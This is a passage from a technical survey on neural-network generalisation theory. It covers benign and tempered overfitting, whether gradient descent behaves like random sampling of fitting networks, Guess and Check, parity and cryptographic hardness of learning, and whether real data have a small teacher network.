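r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ) / λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} λᵢ².

Both equal the number of remaining directions if those directions all have the same variance, and both are smaller if a few dominate. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. If k* is a small enough fraction of n, the noise adds an expected error of about

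σ² (k*/n + n/R_{k*}),

up to constant factors. The first term is the usual cost of estimating k* weights from n noisy examples. The second is the cost of hiding the noise in all the other directions.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 examples, ten directions with variance 1 and a million directions with variance one millionth. Then k* is 10, and the formula gives 0.01 + 0.001, or about 1% of the noise variance σ². In the million weak directions, any two inputs are almost perpendicular, so the weights can store each example's noise along that example's component in those directions. This barely affects predictions for new inputs. If there are instead only as many directions as examples, all with equal variance, the noise adds an error at least proportional to σ².

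The total variance must also be small compared with n times the largest variance, or the learner may miss the signal. In infinitely many dimensions, very few patterns of variances meet these requirements. If λ_k is proportional to 1/(k^α ln^β(k + 1)), overfitting is benign only when α = 1 and β > 1. With finitely many dimensions, many more patterns work, provided the number of dimensions grows faster than the number of examples. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the analysis to learners that minimise other measures of the weights' size, again with most of the signal in a few directions and many weak directions with similar variances.

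Mallinar and colleagues used an approximate formula from statistical physics to calculate the error of kernel regression outside the benign range. Kernel regression is linear regression on a fixed, often infinite set of features. If the eigenvalues λ_k fall as k^(−α) with α above 1, the squared error on noisy labels approaches ασ², so overfitting is tempered. If they fall faster than any power of k, overfitting is typically catastrophic. Very wide ReLU networks can behave like kernel regression with α = (d + 1)/d for inputs on a d-dimensional surface, in which case fitting the noise adds σ²/d to the unavoidable error σ². Overfitting is therefore tempered for any fixed d but becomes nearly benign as d grows.

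Bartlett and colleagues caution that their theorem does not apply directly even to such wide networks, because it assumes that the inputs are linear combinations of independent components.

### Why benign overfitting depends on the task

Shamir (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, showed that benign overfitting on one learning problem can rule it out on another. An interpolator has zero training loss under squared error, absolute error and many other losses, so the shortest weight vector that fits the training data is the same for all of them. On new data, however, the best predictor depends on the loss, so no single predictor can be best for all of them.

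Suppose the label is 0 with probability 90% and 10 with probability 10%, regardless of the input. The best constant prediction is 1 (the mean) under squared error and 0 (the median) under absolute error. If the inputs include a constant coordinate and enough weak directions to absorb the noise, the shortest interpolator predicts about 1 for new inputs. This overfitting is benign under squared error, but under absolute error the expected loss is about 1.8, compared with 1 for always predicting 0.

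A related problem arises when the true function is not linear. In another of Shamir's examples, the label is exp(x), where x is the first coordinate and is spread evenly around zero. The best linear predictor has a positive slope. The other coordinates are random, with variances proportional to the label. The shortest interpolator effectively weights each example in inverse proportion to the squared length of this random part, so examples with large labels count for less. This weighting exactly cancels the trend, and the interpolator's slope goes to zero. The labels contain no noise, but the linear model is misspecified, a case that Bartlett and colleagues' theorem excludes.

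Overfitting does less harm in classification because only the sign of the output matters. The standard linear classifier that fits all the labels is the one with the largest margin. Shamir proved that, with enough weak directions, its weights on the important coordinates minimise a weighted loss that penalises examples on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. These weights often give the right signs even when the numerical outputs are inaccurate. If a linear rule produces the labels and some are then flipped at random, overfitting is benign for almost any distribution of the important coordinates, at least up to some positive flip rate. Under stronger symmetry assumptions, it is benign for every flip rate below 1/2.

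## Whether trained networks behave like randomly drawn ones

The small-teacher theorems describe networks drawn at random from those that fit the training data, whereas people train networks with gradient descent, usually SGD. Researchers usually connect the two through the volume hypothesis, which states that, among the parameter settings that fit real training data, those that generalise well fill most of the volume. If so, an algorithm could generalise without favouring good networks, as long as it did not favour bad ones.

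We can calculate how much preference for bad networks a small-teacher guarantee tolerates. Suppose that, for any training set, training is at most B times as likely as a random draw to land in any given group of fitting networks. On average over training sets, networks with an error above ε make up a share of at most e^(−εn)/p̃ of those that fit, where p̃ is the probability that a random network is teacher-equivalent. Training returns one of them with probability at most B times this share, so it is enough to have

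n ≥ (−ln p̃ + ln B + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. At ε = 0.05, a bias of a million to one costs only about 280 extra examples. In the worked example with the scaled student, even a bias of 10⁶¹⁵⁵ would only double the requirement. But B can be larger still. If training always returns the same setting for a given training set, B can approach the total number of settings, and the bound is then no better than one that counts every possible student. The theorem therefore can't settle whether SGD is close enough to random drawing, and researchers have turned to experiments.

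### Random fits on tiny training sets

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2020) reports training VGG13, a convolutional network, with 11 gradient-based methods and two gradient-free ones. All the resulting networks generalised far better than a linear model. The paper concludes that the shape of the loss function matters more for generalisation than the choice of optimiser. But a network can beat a linear model and still generalise much worse than one trained with the best optimiser.

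Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, proposed the volume hypothesis after a more direct test. They fitted small training sets with Guess and Check, and also with pattern search, which tries changes to the parameters without computing gradients. Both methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

Mingard and colleagues had similarly argued in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021) that SGD returns a function about as often as Bayesian sampling would if the prior were the distribution of functions that random parameters produce. Rough agreement would be enough for the small-teacher theorems, since moderate values of B add so few examples to the number required. Yoshida and colleagues cite the 2021 paper as evidence that SGD resembles uniform sampling from the interpolators, but Peleg and Hein object in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or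 the Architecture* (2024) that the approximation behind it requires infinitely wide networks.

Peleg and Hein also repeated the experiment of Chiang and colleagues and found a flaw in its choice of starting weights. They used LeNet and 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7, and collected 2,000 fitting networks with each method. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1. With those weights, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and Guess and Check 82.8%. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that adjusts the size of the starting weights to each layer, SGD averaged 96.3%, while Guess and Check stayed about the same.

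The size of the weights doesn't affect Guess and Check here, because in a ReLU network without biases, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number multiplies all the outputs by that number without changing the predicted class. Weight size does affect SGD. Large weights produce large outputs, so as soon as every label is right, the loss is close to zero and the gradients almost vanish. Training then practically stops, often with the decision boundary close to the training images, so Chiang and colleagues had in effect compared random networks with barely trained ones.

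In another test, Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found. These networks already had zero training error, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. SGD therefore moved towards networks that generalised better than a typical randomly drawn network with zero training error.

They then varied the size of LeNet, an MLP and a small ResNet (a convolutional network with connections that skip layers), using up to 32 MNIST images or 24 CIFAR-10 images from two classes:

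- **Width.** Wider networks generalised better after SGD. The accuracy of random fits hardly changed, and neither did the probability that a random network fits.
- **Depth.** Deeper networks generalised worse when drawn at random, and the same or worse after SGD. A random deep network was also less likely to fit.

Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. Chiang and colleagues reported that width also helps randomly drawn networks that fit the training data, but they compared networks at equal values of a normalised loss. They normalised by dividing the outputs by a product of the sizes of the weight matrices. When Peleg and Hein divided instead by an estimate of how steeply the output changes with the input, the trend reversed. They base their own conclusions on average test accuracy, which does not depend on how the loss is normalised.

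None of these training sets is large enough to test the small-teacher theorem. With 16 examples and δ = 0.2, the theorem can't guarantee an error below 47% even if half of all random networks are teacher-equivalent. The random LeNets had an error of only about 17%.

### What changes with more data

Guess and Check is too slow for larger training sets, but other methods can show how a typical fit behaves. *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026) used techniques from molecular simulation to estimate how much of the parameter space has each combination of training loss and test performance. In many of its examples with larger training sets, typical networks with low training loss generalised as well as carefully trained ones, or better. In one example, this stopped being true once the network was wide enough.

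Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict with Peleg and Hein. They studied convolutional networks with weights restricted to +1 or −1, on all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that flips a few weights at a time, to count the weight settings that give each combination of training and test accuracy. The walk keeps a running estimate of each count and is less likely to accept a step towards a common combination. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are close to the true relative counts. The longest run took 27 days.

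The table gives test accuracies for the smallest of the three networks, which has 75,958 weights. The random column gives the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit every training example. The number of these settings falls so fast on either side of that accuracy that nearly every randomly drawn one would be close to it. "GD" is gradient descent on the whole training set at once.

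| Dataset | Training examples | Random fit | GD | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient methods generally shrinks as the training set grows. The advantage shrank between 30 and 300 examples in all 12 combinations of three networks, two datasets and two training methods. Between 300 and 600 examples, it shrank in eight combinations and grew in four.

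Part of this shrinkage is unavoidable, because two accuracies that both approach 100% must approach each other. Random fits compare less favourably when measured by the ratio of test errors. With 30 examples from MNIST, the smallest network made 1.7 times as many test errors when drawn at random as when trained by GD, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The results support the idea that typical fits improve quickly with data, but 600 examples are too few to tell whether they eventually match trained networks. Networks with binary weights may also behave differently from ordinary ones.

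Width had a different effect here than Peleg and Hein observed. Doubling the number of hidden neurons made the typical fit more accurate in five of the six comparisons, usually by one to two percentage points. Adding a layer improved accuracy in three comparisons and reduced it in three. Pakman and colleagues attributed these differences to the particular networks and datasets.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) measured the volume of the low-loss region around individual trained networks. They moved away from each network in 500 random directions, recorded how far they got before the training loss exceeded a threshold, and calculated the volume from these distances. An MLP trained on 60 MNIST images had a test accuracy of 67.5%, and one trained on all 60,000 had 97.7%. The second network also fits the 60 images, so training on those 60 could in principle have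 found it. But the region of low loss on those images was much smaller around the second network than around the first.

As the training set grew, nearly all the regions shrank. The regions around networks trained on little data shrank fastest, until the networks that generalised well had the largest regions. Adding wrongly labelled images to the training set produced networks with even smaller regions, which fits the idea that networks in most small regions generalise badly. With little data, then, most of the volume may belong to mediocre networks, and gradient descent finds those. The volume hypothesis would fail on such a training set even though gradient descent tended to reach large regions.

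These measurements are less direct than those of Pakman and colleagues. In a network with 100,000 parameters, a region that extends 1% further in every direction has about 10⁴³² times the volume, so the estimate depends heavily on the longest distance measured. Each estimate also covers only one region, and many small regions can together have more volume than a large one. Fan and colleagues suggest that this explains some exceptions in modular arithmetic and in classifying points on a spiral, where training sometimes found networks whose regions were smaller than those of other networks that also fit the data.

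Volume alone does not explain another result from the arithmetic task. After 500 passes through the data, the network had a low training loss but generalised poorly. Over the next 4,500 passes, the loss hardly changed, but test accuracy rose dramatically and the region around the network shrank. Training kept changing the function the network computed long after the network had fit the training data.

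### When width ruins a random fit

Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that Guess and Check gets worse with width and better with depth in matrix factorisation. The student in this problem is a product of matrices, with or without activation functions between them, and has to recover an unknown matrix from incomplete measurements. The teacher is a low-rank matrix, meaning that all its rows are combinations of a few of them.

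A small example shows why width hurts generalisation. The teacher is the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 6), which has rank one because the second row is three times the first. The learner is given the entries 1, 2 and 3 and has to predict the 6. A student of width k multiplies a 2 × k matrix by a k × 2 matrix, both with independent random entries centred on zero, and divides the result by √k.

If k = 1, the product always has rank one, so every fit predicts 2 · 3/1 = 6. For larger k, each entry of the product is a sum of k random terms. By the central limit theorem, the four entries approach independent Gaussian numbers as k grows. In the limit, fitting three of them gives no information about the fourth, so Guess and Check fills it with a random number centred on zero. Many wide students still compute the same simple teacher, but their share of the students that fit shrinks towards zero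 as k grows.

Depth has the opposite effect. The product of many random matrices of a fixed size stretches one direction far more than the others, so it is close to rank one. A deep student that fits the three known entries will therefore usually predict something close to 6. Gradient descent from small starting weights also tends towards low-rank products, even in wide factorisations. Alexander and colleagues describe their example as the first canonical case where Guess and Check is provably inferior to gradient descent.

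Alexander and colleagues' theorem is compatible with the small-teacher bounds, which depend only weakly on width. The theorem keeps the measurements fixed and lets the width grow, whereas the bounds fix the width. For nonlinear networks, the bounds too stop guaranteeing anything if the width grows while the number of examples stays the same.

The threshold for the deep linear networks of Yoshida and colleagues does not grow with the student, but this does not make them a counterexample. Each example gives the product of the whole matrix with a random input. In the 2 × 2 case, two such examples determine all four entries, so no preference for low rank is needed.

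Image classifiers need not share this weakness. Even an infinitely wide ReLU network with random weights tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so fitting the training images still affects its predictions for new ones. In the wide matrix product, the entries are unrelated, so fitting some of them does not affect the others. This difference probably explains why Peleg and Hein found that width did not harm random fits, although they tested only a limited range of widths. The benefit of depth in matrix factorisation also may not carry over to image classification, because it depends on a low-rank teacher.

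### When good linear classifiers are rare

For linear classifiers, Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney argued in 2021 that most interpolators generalise well. Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, found that this conclusion relies on an assumption about the inputs that holds only when the signal is very strong. In their main example, the inputs of each class form a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. Theisen and colleagues' argument requires the distance between the centres of the two clouds to grow with d. Chen and El Alaoui keep this distance fixed and let the number of examples n grow in proportion to d, with a small ratio α = n/d.

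They proved that all but an exponentially small fraction of the interpolators then have almost the same population error. The error depends on the overlap between the classifier's weights and the line through the two centres, where an overlap of 1 is best. Write λ for the squared distance of each centre from the midpoint. For small α, a classifier that only has to get the training labels right has a typical overlap of about

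α√(2λ/π).

Taking the difference between the average positive and negative inputs instead gives an overlap of about √(αλ), which is much larger when α is small. For λ = 1 and α = 0.1, solving Chen and El Alaoui's equations approximately gives a typical overlap of 0.07 and an error of about 47%, hardly better than guessing. The averaging rule has an overlap of 0.30 and an error of about 38%. Knowing the true centres would reduce the error to 16%.

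The averaging rule may get a few training labels wrong, so it is not always an interpolator. Chen and El Alaoui therefore compared the typical interpolator with two algorithms that fit every label. One was gradient descent, and the other maximised agreement with the averaged data under that constraint. In simulations with 3,000 dimensions and λ = 1, both algorithms beat the typical interpolator at every ratio tested between 0.01 and 1. The interpolators that gradient descent finds are therefore exponentially rare. Here B is exponentially large, and it improves generalisation.

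This does not contradict the small-teacher theorems, which need more examples than this regime provides. The teacher here is the best linear classifier, which has d weights, and the regime has fewer than d examples. If each weight takes one of 16 values, the bound for Guess and Check requires at least 5.5 examples per weight before it guarantees anything better than chance, even without noise. The labels here are also noisy, because the clouds overlap. Chen and El Alaoui compare their setting with the theorem of Harel and colleagues on typical interpolators with noisy labels, whose condition would correspond to at least d² examples.

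The gap closes as n/d grows, because the surviving interpolators get closer together, as they do in the noiseless teacher-student perceptron.

### What gradient descent adds

The implicit bias of gradient descent is its tendency to find certain fits over others with the same training loss. In linear regression, gradient descent from zero finds the shortest weight vector that fits because each step only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. Every other fit also has a part perpendicular to all the training inputs, which makes the vector longer without affecting the training error.

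Suppose a linear teacher has 1,000 weights with a squared length of 1, and the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. A set of 100 noiseless examples determines only the part of the teacher's weight vector that lies in the span of the inputs, which is about a tenth of its squared length. Gradient descent started from zero leaves the perpendicular part at zero, which gives an expected squared error of 0.9. If we instead draw weights from a Gaussian prior with the same typical length as the teacher and keep only those that fit the examples, the perpendicular part is random. This adds another 0.9, and the total of 1.8 is worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. With 1,000 examples, no perpendicular part is left and both errors are zero.

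Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on linearly separable data approaches the classifier with the largest margin. Peleg and Hein observed something similar in LeNet, where widening the network greatly increased the estimated margins of SGD's solutions but only slightly increased those of random fits. They link this to the improvement in test accuracy.

There is no general theory of this kind for deep networks. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) points out that most analyses treat one architecture at a time and many assume that training converges. The solution that training favours also may not suit the task. Shamir's examples showed that the minimum-norm interpolator can predict poorly when the model is misspecified or the loss changes.

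If a small teacher exists and there are enough examples for the bound to apply, a typical fit generalises, and it remains only to explain why gradient descent does not strongly favour the rare fits that don't. With fewer examples, a theory of implicit bias has to explain much more, including the gap between 83% and 96% on 16 images, the benefit of width, and the success of gradient descent in wide matrix factorisations. It also has to explain how training finds a fit at all, since drawing networks at random until one fits would take far too long.

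Even where implicit bias helps, SGD misses much better solutions. When Peleg and Hein trained their narrowest networks on 400 images instead of at most 32, the networks generalised well, so the narrow architecture could represent good solutions that SGD did not find from the smaller sets. They leave open whether a different optimiser could find these solutions, or whether generalising well from so few examples requires a wider network.

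## Small teachers that exist but cannot be found

If a small teacher produced the labels, enough examples will rule out nearly every bad function. A learner still has to find a good one in reasonable time, which can be much harder. Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014) explain in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* that a network with on the order of T² neurons can compute anything a program computes in T steps. The number of examples needed to learn such networks grows only polynomially with T, so the main obstacle is the training time.

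### How long Guess and Check takes

A random student network is equivalent to the teacher with probability p̃, so Guess and Check finds an equivalent one about once in every 1/p̃ draws. The number of examples it needs grows with the logarithm of 1/p̃, but the bound on its running time grows with 1/p̃.

Copying a teacher with 10 inputs, three hidden neurons and one output into a plain student with 20 hidden neurons fixes 3 · 11 + 21 = 54 of the student's parameters. If each parameter has 16 possible values, about 3,300 examples are enough for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. But the expected number of draws could be as high as 16⁵⁴, or about 10⁶⁵. Drawing that many networks at a billion billion per second would take about 3 · 10³⁹ years.

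The search may end sooner, since the copied neurons can occupy any of 6,840 arrangements and a network can fit without being a copy. Still, each extra bit in the teacher's description raises the number of examples required by only about 14 but doubles the bound on the number of draws.

### Parity and the missing gradient

Guess and Check is a crude method, so its slowness doesn't show that the problem is hard. Parity is a better test. Each input consists of d random bits, and the label depends on a secret set of k positions that is the same for every input. The label is +1 if the number of 1s in those positions is even and −1 if it is odd.

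A small network can compute this function. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) builds one from groups of three ReLU neurons. Each group adds up the chosen bits and outputs 1/2 if the sum is one particular even number and 0 if it is any other whole number. The network has one group for each even number up to k, which makes about 3k/2 hidden neurons.

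A small number of examples is enough to identify the chosen bits. Any two different parities disagree on half of all inputs, so a wrong parity fits n random examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If there are M possible parities, log₂(M/δ) examples eliminate all the wrong ones with probability at least 1 − δ. Each example also gives a linear equation, modulo 2, for which bits were chosen, so a computer can find the right parity quickly by Gaussian elimination.

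Gradient descent does much worse. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with 10d hidden neurons, more than enough to represent any parity, on randomly chosen parities. Training became harder as d grew, and at around d = 30 accuracy was still at chance after a reasonable training time.

To see why, let p(x) be the network's output, h(x) the correct label and gⱼ(x) the derivative of the output with respect to parameter j. For the loss ½(p − h)², the gradient with respect to that parameter is

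E[p(x)gⱼ(x)] − E[h(x)gⱼ(x)],

where E is the average over inputs. Only the second term depends on which bits were chosen, and it measures the correlation between gⱼ and the true parity. Different parities are uncorrelated, so they behave like perpendicular vectors of length 1. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared correlations of gⱼ with all M parities add up to at most E[gⱼ²], so their average is at most E[gⱼ²]/M. Summing over the parameters, the part of the gradient that depends on the chosen bits has an average squared length of at most

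G²/M, where G² = Σⱼ E[gⱼ²].

Its typical length is therefore at most G/√M. SGD estimates the gradient from a batch of B examples, which adds a random error of roughly G/√B. This error hides the signal unless the batch contains at least about M examples. The table gives the figures for 30 bits and δ = 0.01.

| Bits chosen | Possible parities (M) | Examples that identify the right one | Typical signal, at most |
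|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,060 | 19 | 1.6% of G |
| 5 | 142,506 | 24 | 0.3% of G |
| 15 | 155 million | 34 | 0.008% of G |
| Any number | 1.07 billion | 37 | 0.003% of G |

The bound holds for any architecture and any setting of the weights, so a larger network doesn't help. The problem is hard only because the designer doesn't know in advance which bits matter.

The argument covers only the average gradient. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from gradients at a list of random inputs, because each of those gradients can reveal a label. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) conjectures that gradient descent could learn random parities in polynomial time from carefully designed starting weights. Known proofs of failure therefore apply only to restricted algorithms. Kearns proved that no efficient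 algorithm learns parities from statistical queries, which are approximate averages over the input distribution. Gradient descent on the whole distribution uses only such averages, so the result applies to it, and later work extended the result to SGD with limits on batch size and numerical precision.

Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that local minima, points where every small change makes the loss worse, need not be the reason gradient descent fails on parity. They studied tree tensor networks, in which small units combine the outputs of separate branches by multiplication. These networks can represent parity, and the paper proves that every local minimum is a global one if its weights are the smallest that compute the same function.

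The loss has very flat saddle points. At one of them, the network gives the same output for every input, and within a small distance r the loss can fall by at most a constant times r^(d/2+1), where d is the number of bits. For 32 bits and r = 0.1, this bound is 10⁻¹⁷ times the constant. A path to lower loss exists, but its slope is too small to help gradient descent much.

### Teachers that no fast algorithm can learn

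Parity has a fast solution that gradient methods don't find, but some other teachers probably have no fast solution at all. Blum and Rivest's *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* gives an early result of this kind for a network with two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each neuron outputs +1 or −1 depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Deciding whether some choice of weights fits a given training set is NP-complete, so no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time unless P = NP.

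The proof encodes the puzzle of dividing items into two sets so that neither set contains all the members of any given group. Each item becomes a negative example with a single 1. Each group becomes a positive example with 1s for all its members, and the all-zero input is also positive. A few extra examples force each hidden neuron to cut off some of the negative examples with a plane. If one plane cut off every member of a group, it would also cut off the group's positive example, so dividing the items according to which plane cuts them off solves the puzzle. Promising that some weights fit would not make them easier to find, since anyone could run an algorithm that relied on the promise on an arbitrary training set and check whether its answer fit.

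This result applies only to proper learners, which must return a network of the same shape. Blum and Rivest also considered a version whose output neuron computes XOR, which is also NP-complete to fit if inputs can take three values. But a single perceptron that also receives the products of all pairs of inputs can fit any training set of bit strings that the XOR network can, and linear programming finds its weights quickly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against taking the theorem as proof that small networks cannot be trained in practice. The restriction to proper learners also matters for ReLU networks. *Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks* (2026) rules out efficient proper online learners for very small ones, even with realisable data, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of logic puzzles.

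Researchers often use cryptography to rule out efficient improper learners. Someone with a secret key can generate labels that look like coin flips to anyone without it. If a small network with the key in its weights computes these labels, that network is a small teacher. An efficient learner that beat chance on new examples would break the cryptography. So if the cryptography is secure, no fast algorithm can distinguish these labels from the random ones in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, even though a small teacher produced them.

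Livni and colleagues report results of this type for networks with one hidden layer of threshold neurons. Under an assumption about average-case complexity, learning is hard even if the number of neurons grows arbitrarily slowly with the number of inputs. These results allow the inputs to follow any distribution over bit strings. Daniely and Vardi showed in 2021 that noiseless ReLU networks with three hidden layers are hard to learn even when the inputs are Gaussian, assuming that certain simple pseudorandom generators exist. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, reduced the number of hidden layers to two.

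Both proofs turn a hard function of bits into a network with Gaussian inputs. The network uses the sign of each input as a bit, with a steep ramp in place of a sudden jump. If an input is so close to zero that the ramp gives an intermediate value, other neurons force the output to zero. Anyone with examples of the hard function can give each bit a random Gaussian size, compute the new label and give the resulting example to a learner for Gaussian inputs. A fast learner for these networks would therefore also learn the hard function.

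Chen and colleagues used parities to prove, without any unproven assumption, that no efficient statistical-query algorithm learns such networks. To extend the result to all efficient algorithms, they assumed that Learning with Rounding is hard. In this lattice problem, one sees random vectors and rounded versions of their products with a secret vector. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) extends the hardness result to networks with one hidden layer if the labels contain a tiny amount of Gaussian noise.

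| Source | Teacher | Inputs | Learners ruled out | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and Rivest | Three threshold neurons | Worst-case bit strings | Proper | P ≠ NP |
| Daniely and Vardi | Three hidden ReLU layers | Gaussian | All efficient ones | Local pseudorandom generators |
| Chen and colleagues | Two hidden ReLU layers | Gaussian | Statistical-query | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Two hidden ReLU layers | Gaussian | All efficient ones | Learning with Rounding |
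| *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* | One hidden layer, slight noise | Gaussian | All efficient ones | Continuous Learning with Errors |

*Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) gives evidence that juntas, which are simpler functions that depend on only a few of their inputs, can also be hard to learn.

These theorems describe how training time grows with the size of the problem, and the ones for Gaussian inputs rule out only very small errors. The teacher in Chen and colleagues' construction also grows with the number of inputs. They note that a known algorithm learns ReLU networks of any depth in time polynomial in the number of inputs if the teacher has a fixed size and no biases, although the time may grow very quickly with the teacher's size.

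A lack of provably fast learners is also weaker evidence of hardness than it may seem. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), finding a learner even slightly faster than exhaustive search would prove that some functions require large circuits. Researchers have no such proof for circuits with two layers of threshold gates, which helps explain why they have no such learner for them either.

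### A gap of 20% in the number of examples

For perceptrons with weights of +1 or −1, theorists have worked out how many examples determine the teacher and how many one algorithm needs to find it. Above about α = 1.25 examples per weight, the teacher is the only such perceptron that fits all the examples. Physicists had calculated this threshold, and *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) proves it and compares it with the threshold for generalised approximate message passing (GAMP). This algorithm keeps an estimate of each weight and its uncertainty, and repeatedly updates them using all the examples. It finds the teacher only above α = 1.493.

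With 1,000 weights, about 1,250 examples therefore determine the teacher, but GAMP needs nearly 1,500, about 20% more, to find it. Between those two numbers, a search through all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ weight settings would succeed, but the paper conjectures that no efficient algorithm does. The gap also depends on which values the weights can take. For a perceptron whose weights are either zero or Gaussian, GAMP achieves the best possible error at every α.

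The gap is larger under a different output rule, in which the label depends on whether the weighted sum is far from zero in either direction, with a cut-off that makes the two labels equally common. The labels then determine the teacher at α = 1, the lowest possible value, since each label provides at most one bit and each weight contains one. GAMP does no better than chance until α = 1.36 and finds the teacher only above α = 1.566. Two hidden neurons are enough to represent this rule, but an ordinary network with two hidden layers learned it only approximately, with far more data.

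*Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (2025) considers a perceptron whose output switches back and forth as the weighted sum of its inputs increases. For some settings, its teacher acts as a one-way function, meaning it is hard to recover the weights from the labels even though the labels are easy to compute from the weights.

### How larger students help

Many of the hardest fitting problems involve a student no larger than its teacher. Safran and Shamir showed in 2018 that such a student's loss can have local minima that aren't global, even with Gaussian inputs and a one-layer ReLU teacher. In their experiments, gradient descent often ended in one of these minima, but did so much less often when the student was slightly larger.

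Livni and colleagues explain why very large students are easy to train. If the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples, and the earlier layers have random weights, the outputs of these neurons will usually be linearly independent across the examples. Output weights can then be chosen to produce any labels, and finding them is a convex problem that standard methods solve quickly. Because the same method fits random labels, its success on the training examples is no evidence that the network will predict new ones correctly, and Livni and colleagues expect such large networks to overfit.

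The small-teacher theorem cannot fill this gap, because it and the easy-fit argument never apply to the same student. For a scaled-neuron student with 16 values per parameter, the theorem's bound requires more than 110 examples per hidden neuron to guarantee an error of 5%, whereas the easy fit requires at most one example per neuron.

In practice, training often fits the data with fewer neurons than that. But if no fast algorithm can learn the teacher, making the student larger doesn't help, because the hardness results for improper learners cover students of every practical size. When the small-teacher theorem applies to such a teacher, most networks that fit the examples generalise. Fast training must then either fail to fit the examples or return one of the rare networks that fit them but generalise badly.

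### Teachers that gradient descent does learn

Recent work identifies many teachers that are easy to learn. In a single-index model, the label is a function σ(z) of one weighted sum of d Gaussian inputs, z = w* · x. The information exponent, s, is the lowest degree of polynomial in z that correlates with the label. *The Generative Leap* (2025) notes that analyses of gradient descent typically require on the order of d examples when s is 1 or 2, and d^(s−1) when s is larger.

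The information exponent can overstate the difficulty. The label z³ − 3z is uncorrelated with z and z², so its information exponent is 3. But the label exceeds 2 only when z does, so replacing the label with a yes/no value for whether it is above 2 gives a new label that correlates with z. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent achievable by transforming the label, and here it is 1. For 1,000-dimensional inputs, this reduces the number of examples needed from the order of a million to the order of a thousand. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) shows that the learning rate can determine which exponent governs SGD.

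Transforming the labels doesn't help with parity. The label has only two values, so a transformation can at most rename them, and the parity of k bits is uncorrelated with every function of fewer than k of those bits.

Multi-index models, in which the label depends on a few weighted sums, are closer to a narrow teacher. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) proves that a two-layer network, trained one layer at a time, can learn a broad class of them with on the order of d examples and d² time, which is close to the best any method could do. The theorem excludes some staircase-like teachers, in which a learner can detect certain directions only after it has learned others. *The Generative Leap* also covers some deep ReLU teachers with a narrow first layer.

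Natural data may resemble these teachers more than they resemble parity. In a parity, any k − 1 of the chosen bits give no information about the label, whereas part of a photograph often shows what is in it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested how much partial hints matter. Each input was a set of k images of sloping lines, and the label was the parity of the number that sloped one way. When they gave the network only this label, training slowed sharply as k grew and eventually made no progress. When they also gave it the slope of each line, it learned much faster.

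Furman and colleagues argue that practical targets must have some property that hard targets lack, because networks can express both but can efficiently learn only the practical ones. The existence of a small teacher is therefore not enough to explain why training succeeds. A failure to train a small network also does not show that no small teacher exists. Buzaglo and colleagues make this point about ImageNet, where standard training might not find a narrow teacher even if one exists.

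## Whether real data have a small teacher

The small-teacher theorems show that if a small network produced the labels, most networks that fit those labels also generalise. Nobody has shown that a real dataset such as ImageNet meets this condition, which may account for most of the explanation. A uniform prior over a wide network's parameters favours functions that narrow networks can compute, so assuming that such a function produced the labels means assuming that the prior suits the task. The theorems turn the question of why large networks predict well on photographs into the question of why a narrow network could label photographs correctly, which their proofs do not address.

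### Simple classes and simple functions

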